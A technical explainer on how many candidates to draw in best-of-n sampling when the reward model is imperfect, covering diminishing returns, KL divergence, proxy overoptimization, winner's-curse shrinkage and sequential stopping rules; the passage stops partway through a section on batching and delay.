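# Choosing how many candidates to select from when the score is imperfect

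## The choice: how many candidates to draw before picking one by an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from a generative model without retraining it. The system sends the model one prompt n times, scores each output and returns the one with the highest score. Some writers call this reranking or rejection sampling. Whoever runs the system has to choose n, and if n is too small, the system may never draw the good outputs the model can produce. Raising n uses more compute on every prompt and can even make the returned output worse, because the score only estimates what people want.

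When a language model writes eight programs for one programming problem, a thorough test suite would show which of them work, but such suites are scarce. According to *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), carefully curated suites typically come from programming contests and are expensive to obtain. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second model that reads a program, without running it, and gives a higher score to programs more likely to be correct. Choosing by this score worked about as well as choosing by machine-written unit tests, at a tenth of the latency. An off-the-shelf scoring model did less well. With eight programs per problem from a single generator on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, selecting by its scores reached 37.7% correct, compared with 43.6% for a unit-test method.

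Working systems use variations of the same method. Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence research group drew 10 candidate repairs for each software issue, kept the three that passed the most model-written tests, and then chose among those three in a separate step. R&D World reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on a benchmark of real software issues in single runs. It scored 82% when Anthropic drew several attempts, discarded patches that broke visible tests, and let an internal scoring model choose among the rest. The tests and the scoring model each contributed to that gain, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

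### The terms

A *candidate* is one of several outputs for the same prompt, from which the system keeps one. The system chooses using a *proxy score*, an imperfect number that takes little compute to produce. The score often comes from a *reward model*, which predicts how good a response is and is usually trained on pairs of outputs with one marked as better.

The *gold score* is the trusted but expensive measure of what people want, such as careful human judgement or a full test suite. For code it is usually all or nothing because, as *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) explains, a program that fails one edge case is still wrong, and the fraction of tests it passes partly reflects how many tests happen to cover that failure. The gold score also has to stay separate from the proxy. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) notes that in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, the three assertions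 printed in the prompt are the same tests used for grading. A system that selected programs by those assertions would be selecting by the gold score itself, so its results would provide no evidence about an imperfect proxy.

A candidate's *score rank*, written u, is the share of candidates for the same prompt that score below it, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n uses only these ranks. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged. Ranks can also be compared across prompts, unlike raw reward-model scores, where a 3 may be ordinary for one prompt and exceptional for another.

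*Selection strength* is how strongly the procedure favors candidates with high proxy scores. In best-of-n, it is n. If a system draws one candidate at a time and stops when a score is good enough, the threshold determines selection strength. In training, it is how far the model has moved from its starting point.

### Why each further candidate adds less

Even when the proxy orders candidates exactly as the gold score would, each additional candidate adds less than the one before. A single candidate's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n candidates ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's average rank is n/(n+1).

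*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same figure without calculus. Suppose we draw n+1 candidates, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as a rival. Each candidate is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is among the n with probability n/(n+1). Ties break this symmetry, so the paper proves n/(n+1) as an upper bound on how often best-of-n beats a single draw, counting a tie as half a win. If a model can give only two answers, with equal probability, the rate levels off at 0.75 as n grows.

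Candidate n+1 raises the average rank by

(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

The factor 1/(n+1) is the chance that the new candidate is the best so far, and if so, 1/(n+2) is the average amount by which it beats the previous best. Both shrink as n grows, so the expected gain falls roughly as 1/n².

| n | Average rank of the winner | Rank added by one more candidate | Average quality gain over a single draw, in standard deviations | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
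|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.0033 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.00023 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

The fourth column assumes a perfect score and quality that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The table includes it because a small gain in rank can be a large gain in quality. Going from 16 to 64 candidates adds only 0.043 of rank, but under a normal distribution it adds more than half a standard deviation of quality, because the rare candidates at the top are much better than the merely good ones. The gains follow a different pattern for programs that either work or fail. If each program works with probability 0.3, a perfect selector returns a working one 76% of the time from four candidates and 99.7% of the time from 16, so drawing more than 16 adds almost nothing.

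### Selection strength grows with the logarithm of n

The last column of the table is the usual measure of how far best-of-n moves the output away from what the model would have produced in a single draw. It is a *KL divergence*: take the outputs of the new distribution, compute for each the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the calculation is short. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has density 1, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n−1)·log u over the winner's rank. The average of log u is −1/n, which leaves

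KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Once n is moderately large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence, whether the step is from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached about 6 nats with 1,000 candidates and needed 60,000 to reach about 10. Someone comparing settings should therefore try n = 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, because a step as small as 60 to 64 makes no difference that matters except to the cost.

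Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although the literature had treated it as exact for years. In their two-answer example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which holds for long programs or essays at moderate n. It fails for short factual answers. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose at around 20 candidates. In such cases n overstates the selection strength because most of the extra candidates are repeats. KL divergence also isn't comparable between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model against the proxy, produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

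The divergence also limits what selection can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models gold scores as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and proves that no selection method can raise the average gold score by more than σ·√(2·KL). At n = 64 the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, and best-of-n with a perfect score comes close, with a gain of 2.34. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that the square-root limit holds for any scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

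### Two reasons to stop

With a perfect proxy, the only reason to stop drawing candidates is that the expected improvement from the next one doesn't justify the effort of drawing it. With an imperfect proxy, there can be a second reason, because beyond some number of candidates n, the chosen candidate's gold score may fall while its proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues measured this in an artificial setting because collecting enough human labels was too expensive. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. As selection against a proxy grew stronger, the large model's score, called the gold score, first rose and later fell. The *peak* is the selection strength at which the average gold score is highest. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call it the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward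 Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The more candidates a system draws, the more likely it is that the top-scoring output is one the proxy overrates.

True quality can keep rising with n even when the proxy is imperfect. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, the noise only reduces the gain. When the two have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real, and that half keeps growing with n. True quality falls only when the proxy's errors make the candidates at the very top of its ranking worse, on average, than those slightly below.

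Rules that weigh improvement against time don't account for errors in the score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a careful rule of this kind. After each batch, it uses the best score so far and the time the batch took to decide whether to continue, and it draws another batch only if the expected improvement in the reward model's score rank outweighs the predicted time. Since the system keeps its earlier best if nothing beats it, the expected improvement is never negative, and if drawing candidates took no time, the rule would always choose the largest batch available. This is correct as long as the reward model is right about the top candidates, but the rule can't detect when the model is wrong.

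Cheaper generation makes the omission worse. Suppose one more candidate costs as much as 0.001 of rank is worth. The formula above then gives a stopping point of n = 31. If new hardware cuts the price to a tenth, the stopping point rises to n = 99. If true quality peaks at n = 40, the developer stopped before the peak at the old price only by luck, and now loses quality by drawing past it.

Choosing n only by where the gold score peaks errs in the opposite direction. If the gold score rises slowly all the way to n = 1,000, this rule gives 1,000, even though the last 900 candidates raise the winner's rank by less than 0.01. Stopping when the gain in gold score from one more candidate drops below its cost works in both cases, though the gold scores are hard to get. If quality rises to a single peak and then declines, this stopping point is never beyond the peak, because the gain there is negative.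 For this reason, the *cap*, the limit someone sets on n, will often be well below the estimated peak.

### What the person setting n has to know

The first consideration is the resources needed to generate and score each candidate and how long the user has to wait, because these are the easiest to find out. Jacobson and colleagues observe that when a server produces candidates in parallel, the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and that on a busy server some candidates have to queue. Sixteen candidates may therefore take barely longer than four when the server is quiet, but several times as long when it is busy.

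The gain from selection scales with the spread of quality between candidates for the same prompt, which is the σ in the bound from Aouad and colleagues. A prompt whose candidates are all right or all wrong gains nothing from selection at any n. This spread can't be determined from the average quality of the model's output. If half the programs are correct, every prompt may have a mix of good and bad candidates, in which case selection helps a great deal, or half the prompts may always succeed and the other half always fail, in which case selection doesn't help.

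The proxy's accuracy at the top ranks matters more as n grows. Gui and colleagues stress that at n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates almost half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while barely changing overall accuracy. Published accuracies often come from comparing two responses at a time. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, cites evidence that accuracy over many candidates of varied quality predicts best-of-n results better than pairwise accuracy does, but the correlation is still weak. Even so, in the data of Gui and colleagues, ordinary accuracy identified the risky reward models about as well as their own measure of the top ranks did.

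The amount of data used to train the proxy also limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed σ·√(2·log(1+2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A proxy trained on little data runs out of useful information early, and drawing more candidates cannot make up for that. The proof relies on a stylised model, but when they tested the predicted growth with M and KL on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

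Last, the person has to know whether they can get gold scores, and for how many candidates. Running a full test suite takes computer time, and expert judgement may cost more than generating the candidates. Someone without gold scores can still work out when the expected gain in proxy score no longer justifies drawing more candidates, but has no direct way to tell whether quality has begun to fall. Gui and colleagues warn that even with good gold scores, a curve that is still rising at the largest n in the data gives no assurance about any larger n.

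## Setting a fixed number of candidates from cost

For a developer who sets one n for every prompt, weighing gain against cost comes down to a short formula. Write G(n) for the average gold score of the candidate that best-of-n keeps, and c for the cost of one candidate in the same units. The net value of drawing n candidates is G(n) − c·n, and going from n to n+1 changes it by G(n+1) − G(n) − c. If each candidate adds less than the one before, the best n is the first at which

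G(n+1) − G(n) < c.

The rule comes from Stigler (1961), who asked in *The Economics of Information* how many sellers a buyer should visit before buying from the cheapest. He concluded that the buyer should continue until another visit costs as much as it saves on average. In one of his examples, Chicago dealers' prices for a Chevrolet model in February 1959 had a standard deviation of $42. If such prices are roughly normal, visiting a second dealer saves the buyer $24 on average, a third another $12 and a fourth another $8. A buyer who values the time for each visit at $10 should therefore visit three dealers. Stigler credits Robert Solow with a proof that these average savings shrink with every visit, whatever the distribution of prices, so the buyer does not risk stopping just before a large gain.

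Stigler's buyer decides how many visits to make before setting out, but stopping as soon as a good price turns up works better. By stopping this way, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) matched best-of-n's reward with 15 to 35% fewer candidates in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. A fixed n is still common because a server can generate all the candidates at once.

### The normal case

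Stigler's buyer also sees each price exactly, whereas best-of-n sees only a proxy score. Suppose that gold scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the two among candidates for the same prompt. By ordinary linear regression, a candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations above the prompt's average has a gold score that is, on average, ρσz above the average. Best-of-n keeps the candidate with the largest z. If m(n) is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, then

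expected gold gain over a single draw = ρ·σ·m(n).

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives m(n), the expected value of the largest of n draws, as the integral of n·x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x), where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is easier to use in a spreadsheet: m(n) ≈ (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. At n = 22 it gives 1.909, and the exact value is 1.910.

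The table shows the gold score that one more candidate adds when σ = 1.

| Step | Gain with ρ = 1 | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.564 | 0.282 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.0428 | 0.0214 |
| 12 to 13 | 0.0388 | 0.0194 |
| 21 to 22 | 0.0205 | 0.0103 |
| 22 to 23 | 0.0195 | 0.0097 |

If each candidate costs c = 0.02 and the score is perfect, the best number of candidates is 22, because the 23rd would add only 0.0195. With ρ = 0.5, the 13th candidate adds less than it costs, so the best number is 12.

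Both ρ and σ have to be measured among candidates for the same prompt. Pooling candidates across prompts makes the correlation too high if the proxy mostly separates easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help choose among answers to one prompt, and too low if the proxy's scale shifts from prompt to prompt. Stigler noted that a buyer in a new market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so doesn't know how long to search. A developer with a new kind of task has the same problem with σ, and needs gold scores for several candidates on each of a sample of prompts before using the formula. To set a single n for all prompts, the average of ρσ over the sampled prompts is enough.

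### Why a weaker proxy means fewer candidates

When each candidate adds to the cost, a less reliable score is a reason to draw fewer candidates. Someone who must reach a given quality would need more. A perfect score gains 1.03σ from four candidates, while a score with ρ = 0.5 needs 32 to match it. But at 0.02 each, candidates 13 to 32 cost 0.40 together and add only 0.22 to the gain. The correlation multiplies every gain and doesn't change the cost, so the best number of candidates depends only on c/(ρσ), and halving ρ has the same effect on it as doubling the cost per candidate.

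With normal errors the gold score never falls as n grows, so the smaller n follows from cost alone.

A developer who uses the proxy's own gains in the rule will draw far too many candidates. With σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the noise has variance 3 and proxy scores have a standard deviation of 2, so as n grows, the selected candidate's proxy score rises four times as fast as its gold score. Judged by proxy gains, the 40th candidate still appears to justify its cost of 0.02. But the true net value, ρσm(n) − cn, falls from 0.57 at n = 12 to 0.28 at n = 40.

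By comparison, small mistakes in n barely lower the net value. Under the same assumptions, 8 candidates give a net value of 0.55 and 16 give 0.56. A rough estimate of ρ is therefore good enough for most purposes, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Shrinking the winner's score

The winner's curse inflates the winning proxy score even if every score is correct on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this effect in business decisions. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever acts on it gets an average of 0.85 less than expected. With 30 options, the shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

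Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their 2007 correction to that article, they traced the original figures to a simulation error. With true values one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22 as the article reported.

The remedy is to pull the score back toward the average before reporting it. If proxy and gold are on the same scale, with average μ for the prompt, the best estimate of gold for a candidate with proxy score s is

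μ + ρ²·(s − μ).

In the running example, the winner of 12 candidates has a proxy score 3.26 above the average and a gold score 0.81 above it, a quarter as much, because ρ² = 0.25. For a reward model whose scores are in arbitrary units, μ + ρσz gives the corresponding estimate of the gold score. Neither formula contains n, but a larger n produces a higher winning proxy score, so the same proportional correction removes more.

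Shrinking the scores doesn't change which candidate wins if they all have the same average and the same noise. It matters when someone uses the score for another decision, such as whether to release the winner. Suppose a team ships a patch only if its quality is at least one standard deviation above the model's average. The raw score of 3.26 meets that threshold, but the corrected score of 0.81 does not.

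The order can change when the system has scored some candidates more carefully than others. In the same example, a candidate with one judgement of 3 above the average has an estimated gold score 0.75 above it. A candidate with three independent judgements averaging 2 above ranks higher, at 1.0, because averaging three judgements raises ρ² to 0.5.

These calculations depend on accurate values of μ, σ and ρ. If prompts differ in how much their candidates vary, a single correction will be too strong for some and too weak for others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem in experiments by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. The factors share a common distribution, so each experiment's estimate still uses data from the others.

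### More candidates or better scores

The money for another candidate could instead pay for a second judgement of the candidates already drawn. Suppose that σ = 1, that one judgement has noise variance 3, and that a draw and a judgement each cost one unit. Averaging r independent judgements reduces the noise variance to 3/r, so ρ = √(r/(r+3)). With 24 units to spend, the choices include these:

| Candidates | Judgements of each | ρ | Gold gain |
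|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.815 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.632 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.707 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.791 | 0.814 |

Dropping a third of the candidates and judging the rest twice raises the gain by a tenth. Going down to four candidates erases that improvement because too few remain to choose from.

The best split between drawing and judging depends on the noise and on the resources each takes. If one judgement had a noise variance of only 1/3, judging 12 candidates once each would gain 1.41, and judging eight twice each would gain 1.32. When draws take more resources relative to judgements, it is better to judge each candidate more times. For example, suppose the noise is at its original level, a draw takes ten times the resources of a judgement, and the budget is equivalent to 120 judgements. Judging ten candidates twice each then gains 0.97, and judging eight candidates five times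 each gains 1.13.

The earlier n of 12 was therefore the best for one particular way of scoring. If the cost of 0.02 is 0.01 for the draw and 0.01 for the judgement, the developer can do better by drawing nine candidates and judging each three times. This raises the total cost from 0.24 to 0.36, but it also raises the net value from 0.57 to 0.69. Anyone setting n should try two or three levels of scoring effort and apply the marginal rule at each.

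Operations researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which a manager simulates several factory or supply-chain designs and picks one. Most of their procedures aim for a high probability of picking the best design. Chick and Gans (2007), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, object that statistical significance isn't financial significance, and instead maximise the expected value of the chosen design minus the cost of simulating. In Smith and Winkler's example of three equal options, the chance of picking any particular one is only a third, yet a "wrong" pick loses nothing. Likewise, in best-of-n, rarely finding the very best candidate doesn't justify more judging if the top few are nearly as good as each other.

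Chick and Gans derive a formula for the variance of the estimates after simulation, which reduces to the ρ²σ² used here. But they take the list of designs as given, so their only cost is running simulations. In best-of-n, creating each option also has a cost, so there are two numbers to set.

Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach*, stop discounting future value and keep only a cost per run, which suits answers that arrive in seconds. In their test with ten designs, the best plan fixed in advance used 1,400 runs and came within 1.3% of the value of perfect information. Choosing each run based on the results so far took about 240 runs and came closer. Their runs cost very little relative to the stakes, so a developer with expensive judgements shouldn't expect a fixed plan to get as close.

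### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The table above assumes that each judgement's error is independent, but part of the error is usually common to all judgements of a candidate. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate the same long answer every time, and a test suite that lacks an edge case will miss the same bug on every run. A reward model normally gives identical text an identical score, so running it again adds no information.

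Let the shared part of the error have variance b and the independent part variance e. Averaging r judgements leaves noise variance b + e/r, so ρ can't exceed σ/√(σ² + b), however large r is. Here are the gains for the same budget of 24 when the noise variance of a single judgement, b + e, is 3.

| Candidates × judgements | No shared error | One third shared | Two thirds shared |
|---|---|---|---|
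| 12 × 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| 8 × 2 | 0.900 | 0.822 | 0.761 |
| 6 × 3 | 0.896 | 0.776 | 0.694 |

If the two judgements share a third of their noise, the second is barely worth making, and if they share two thirds, it lowers the gain. Comparing the judgements with gold scores can show which case applies, but checking whether they agree with each other can't, because judgements that share an error agree about it. A different judge or rubric may also help, to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

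### What to put in c

The cost c is the total cost of the output tokens, scoring calls, and any extra waiting time that one more candidate adds. It includes human review only if people read every candidate. If a reviewer reads only the winner, review time does not depend on n, and including it in c would make the chosen n too small.

Scoring also has a start-up cost, which affects whether to use best-of-n at all. A single candidate needs no score, but two candidates need two scoring calls, and someone has to build the scorer first. Chick and Gans consider the same question for a simulation tool that costs $250,000 and takes three months to build. In one of their cases, where the manager thinks a new design is equally likely to help or hurt, the tool adds $1.7 million to the expected value. If the manager already expects the design to gain more than $5.1 million, the tool isn't worth building.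 Similarly, a reward model adds little on tasks where nearly every first draft is fine.

Delay is harder to account for because it doesn't grow steadily with n. Chick and Gans apply a discount for delay, so each run slightly reduces the value of whatever the manager eventually chooses. Jacobson and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount for each candidate and another for each unit of waiting time. In one illustration, they subtract as much for a unit of waiting as for 100 candidates. If a server can run eight candidates at once, the ninth may double the wait, while the tenth to sixteenth add almost nothing. The marginal rule would stop at eight even if 16 were better, so when delay rises in steps like this, it is safer to compare total net value at 8, 16 and 24.

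Gain and cost then need a common unit, and money is usually the simplest. For tasks with a right answer, the gain is the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the value of a success. If a working patch saves an engineer $30 of time and each candidate costs $0.20 to draw and test, another candidate has to raise the chance of a working patch by at least 0.67 percentage points. If 30% of candidates work and the tests are perfect, the 11th candidate is the last to meet that threshold.

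Graded quality has no obvious price, but past decisions can imply one. If a company willingly pays $0.04 more per answer for a larger model whose average gold score is half a standard deviation higher, then σ is worth at least $0.08 to the company. For a candidate that costs $0.0016, c is then at most 0.0016/0.08 = 0.02, the figure used above.

Measuring improvement by score rank avoids having to put a value on raw reward, but a rise in rank from 0.90 to 0.95 counts the same whether a prompt's answers are nearly equal or differ enormously. Jacobson and colleagues, who use ranks, point out that when the score measures correctness, using ranks optimises performance relative to each prompt, whereas maximising average accuracy requires the untransformed score.

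The value of a better answer also depends on how often people will use it. Stigler multiplied the expected saving per item by the quantity the buyer wanted. A function that thousands of programs will call justifies more candidates than a script someone will run once, even though each candidate costs the same.

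## Stopping one candidate at a time

A system that scores each candidate as it arrives can stop at the first one that is good enough. It may need only one or two draws for some prompts, and it draws more only when good candidates are slow to appear. Kalayci and colleagues take their stopping rule from the economist Martin Weitzman, who solved what is now called the Pandora's box problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In this problem, a person pays a fee to open each closed box and finds a prize inside. They can stop at any time and keep the best prize so far. Weitzman's boxes may differ in their fees and likely prizes, but the candidates for one prompt come from the same model and take about the same compute to generate, so they correspond to identical boxes.

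### The reservation value

Let v be the score of the next candidate and c its cost in the same units. If the best score so far is z, another draw improves it by v − z when v is higher and by nothing otherwise. The average improvement is E[(v − z)₊], where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. It shrinks as z rises. The *reservation value* τ is the score at which it equals the cost:

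E[(v − τ)₊] = c.

The system stops as soon as its best score reaches τ.

This rule is optimal even though it considers only the next draw. When the best score so far is below τ, the expected gain from one more draw exceeds its cost, so stopping can't be best. When the best score is at or above τ, the expected gain from the next draw is no more than its cost. The same is true of every later draw because the best score never falls, so no plan for further draws has an expected gain greater than its expected cost. This result holds if the system knows the score distribution, keeps its earlier candidates and has the same cost for every draw. It also holds when the number of draws is limited, so a developer can add a cap without changing τ.

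The expected net value of the uncapped rule is τ. If a draw reaches τ with probability p, the system makes 1/p draws on average, for an expected total cost of c/p. By the definition of τ, the accepted candidate exceeds τ by c/p on average, so subtracting the cost leaves τ.

Score ranks make the calculation easy because every rank is equally likely. The average improvement over τ is (1 − τ)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives τ = 1 − √(2c). At c = 0.005 per candidate, τ is 0.9. One draw in ten reaches it, and the accepted candidate's average rank is 0.95. The proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that if a share p of draws pass a threshold, an accepted candidate outscores a fresh draw with probability 1 − p/2, which is also 0.95 when p is 0.1.

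| Method | Average draws | Average rank | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at rank 0.9 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| Best fixed count | 13 | 0.929 | 0.065 | 0.864 |
| Fixed count with equal rank | 19 | 0.950 | 0.095 | 0.855 |

Jacobson and colleagues derive that, for any n, the sequential rule matches the average rank achieved by a fixed count of n draws while using a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2n) fewer draws. The saving is therefore always less than half.

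The number of draws varies a lot. In this example, about half of all prompts stop within seven draws, but one in ten needs more than 22 and one in a hundred more than 44. A cap of 30 would cut off only 4% of prompts. It would lower the expected net value by about 0.001, because the best of 30 candidates is usually close to the threshold.

With an imperfect proxy, the developer has to convert the expected improvement in proxy score into gold units before comparing it with the cost of another draw. In the earlier normal example, with σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.02, the best fixed count was 12 and its net value was 0.57. If z is a draw's proxy score in standard deviations above average, the threshold t solves 0.5·E[(z − t)₊] = 0.02. This gives t = 1.36, an average of 11.5 draws and a net value of 0.68. Since the average number of draws barely changes, nearly all of the gain in net value comes from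 stopping sooner on prompts where a high score appears early and drawing more on the others.

A developer who treats raw proxy gains as real gains would set the threshold at 1.94 instead. The system would then make 38 draws on average, and the net value would drop to 0.40. A sequential rule with an uncorrected score can therefore do worse than a well-chosen fixed count.

### Learning the threshold while drawing

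For a new prompt, the system has to learn the score distribution from the candidates it draws. Michael Rothschild analysed this problem in 1974 for buyers who learn about prices as they search. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites his work in support of a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about the distribution and updates it after every draw.

A fixed threshold can fail when the system learns about the score distribution as it draws. Suppose that for some prompts every candidate scores 3, that for the others each candidate scores 4 or 10 with equal probability, and that each draw reduces the payoff by 1. If the first candidate scores 3, the system should stop, because every other candidate will score 3 as well. If it scores 4, the system should draw again, because it has an even chance of gaining 6. A fixed threshold can't do both, because any threshold that accepts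 a 3 also accepts a 4.

Kalayci and colleagues keep the threshold but estimate it from the scores so far, and they deliberately estimate it high. If the estimate is too low, the system stops and never gets the data that would correct it. If it is too high, the system makes some extra draws, and their scores improve the estimate. The method is called UCB Pandora's box, after the upper confidence bound it uses for τ. Once the system has drawn a minimum number of candidates, it goes through these steps after each new one:

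1. It takes the exponential of every score, keeps the values above the median and fits an exponential distribution to them. The fit has one free parameter, the average distance above the median.
2. It computes a high and a low version of that parameter by multiplying it by 1 ± √(log k · log(1/δ)/k), where k is the number of candidates so far and δ controls how cautious the bounds are. With δ = 0.1, the margin is 59% after 20 candidates and 33% after 100.
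3. From the low version, it estimates the 99th percentile of scores for this prompt and uses that as a benchmark, κ.
4. It converts each score v to an acceptance rate, 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ), with a maximum of 1. A candidate at the benchmark gets 1, a candidate one point below it gets 0.54, and a candidate two points below gets 0.24.
5. From the high version, it works out how acceptance rates are distributed and solves for τ. It stops if the best candidate's acceptance rate has reached τ.

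The conversion in step 4 puts prompts on a common scale. Kalayci and colleagues interpret the acceptance rate as roughly the probability that a user would accept the answer, so c becomes a fraction of the value of an accepted answer.

The fit in step 1 still depends on the reward model's units. Jacobson and colleagues tested the fit on ArmoRM, a reward model whose scores for one prompt typically have a standard deviation below 0.01. With 80 candidates, the error in the estimated rank of the best one was more than 1.5 times as large with raw scores as with rescaled scores. Anyone using this fit should therefore first divide the scores by their typical within-prompt standard deviation.

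For exponentially distributed scores, Kalayci and colleagues prove that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss from not knowing the distribution is at most a multiple of the average score μ. The multiple depends only on δ. With a known distribution, the net value is μ·log(μ/c), which grows as c, the amount deducted for each draw, shrinks. The loss therefore matters less when c is small enough to allow many draws.

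Their experiments used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for language models, and 100 from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preference labels. They paired four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with two reward models, generated 960 responses per prompt and replayed them in 100 random orders. When fixed and sequential sampling used the same average number of draws, the response chosen by sequential sampling had the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting ties as half.

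The saving of 15 to 35% comes from a simpler variant that doesn't use a cost. The developer picks a target acceptance rate, and the system stops when its best candidate reaches it. For targets of 0.75 and above, the saving grew from about 15% to about 35% as the target became stricter. Kalayci and colleagues compared each prompt with the fixed count that gave the same average acceptance rate on that prompt. This is a demanding comparison, because a real system with a fixed count would use the same count for every prompt. But the result doesn't show that the cost-based rule saves as much.

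### Starting from a prior

Wan and colleagues assume that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. Their method, BEACON, starts from a prior that favours no particular values, so it needs three candidates before it can apply its stopping rule. After each further candidate, it updates its estimates of the mean and spread, then divides the best score's distance above the mean by the spread. It looks up the result in a precomputed table, which gives the cost at which another draw is no longer worthwhile. The system stops if the actual cost, also divided by the spread, is at least that high.

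The table accounts for how much the system will learn from later scores. Wan and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the last draw the cap allows, and one table serves every prompt with the same cap. A larger spread of scores favours continuing, since a big improvement is more likely. A single terrible candidate could therefore prolong the search needlessly by making the spread look larger than it is. To prevent this, the system replaces any score below the estimated first percentile with the mean when it updates.

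Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with always drawing 32 candidates, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The average number of candidates drawn is in brackets.

| Model | Maths, 32 draws | Maths, BEACON | Win rate, 32 draws | Win rate, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
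| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% (15.8) | 25.0% | 23.5% (14.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% (6.5) | 36.0% | 33.5% (7.8) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% (5.0) | 94.0% | 92.8% (4.0) |

BEACON used 51 to 88% fewer draws, but quality was slightly lower in every case, so these savings can't be compared with the 15 to 35% that Kalayci and colleagues found at equal quality. Most of the gain from best-of-n comes from the early candidates, and a fixed count of seven or eight would also have saved about three quarters of the draws. The main comparison has no best-of-n result at such a count, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from stopping at the right moment and how much from drawing fewer candidates.

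In *LAND* (2026), Oostermeijer and Jones use scores from other prompts instead of an uninformative prior. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the method fits a mixture of score distributions to a set of calibration prompts and stops when the expected improvement from another response falls below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that the system generates a given number of responses on average. A developer who knows the total budget but can't say what a better answer is worth could still use such a rule.

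### Batches and delay

Drawing ten candidates one after another takes about ten times as long as drawing them in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues argue that a service with users waiting should rarely double the delay to halve its computing, so they allow at most two batches. If the best candidate in the first batch has rank u, a second batch of N candidates raises the best rank by an average of

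N/(N+1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N+1).

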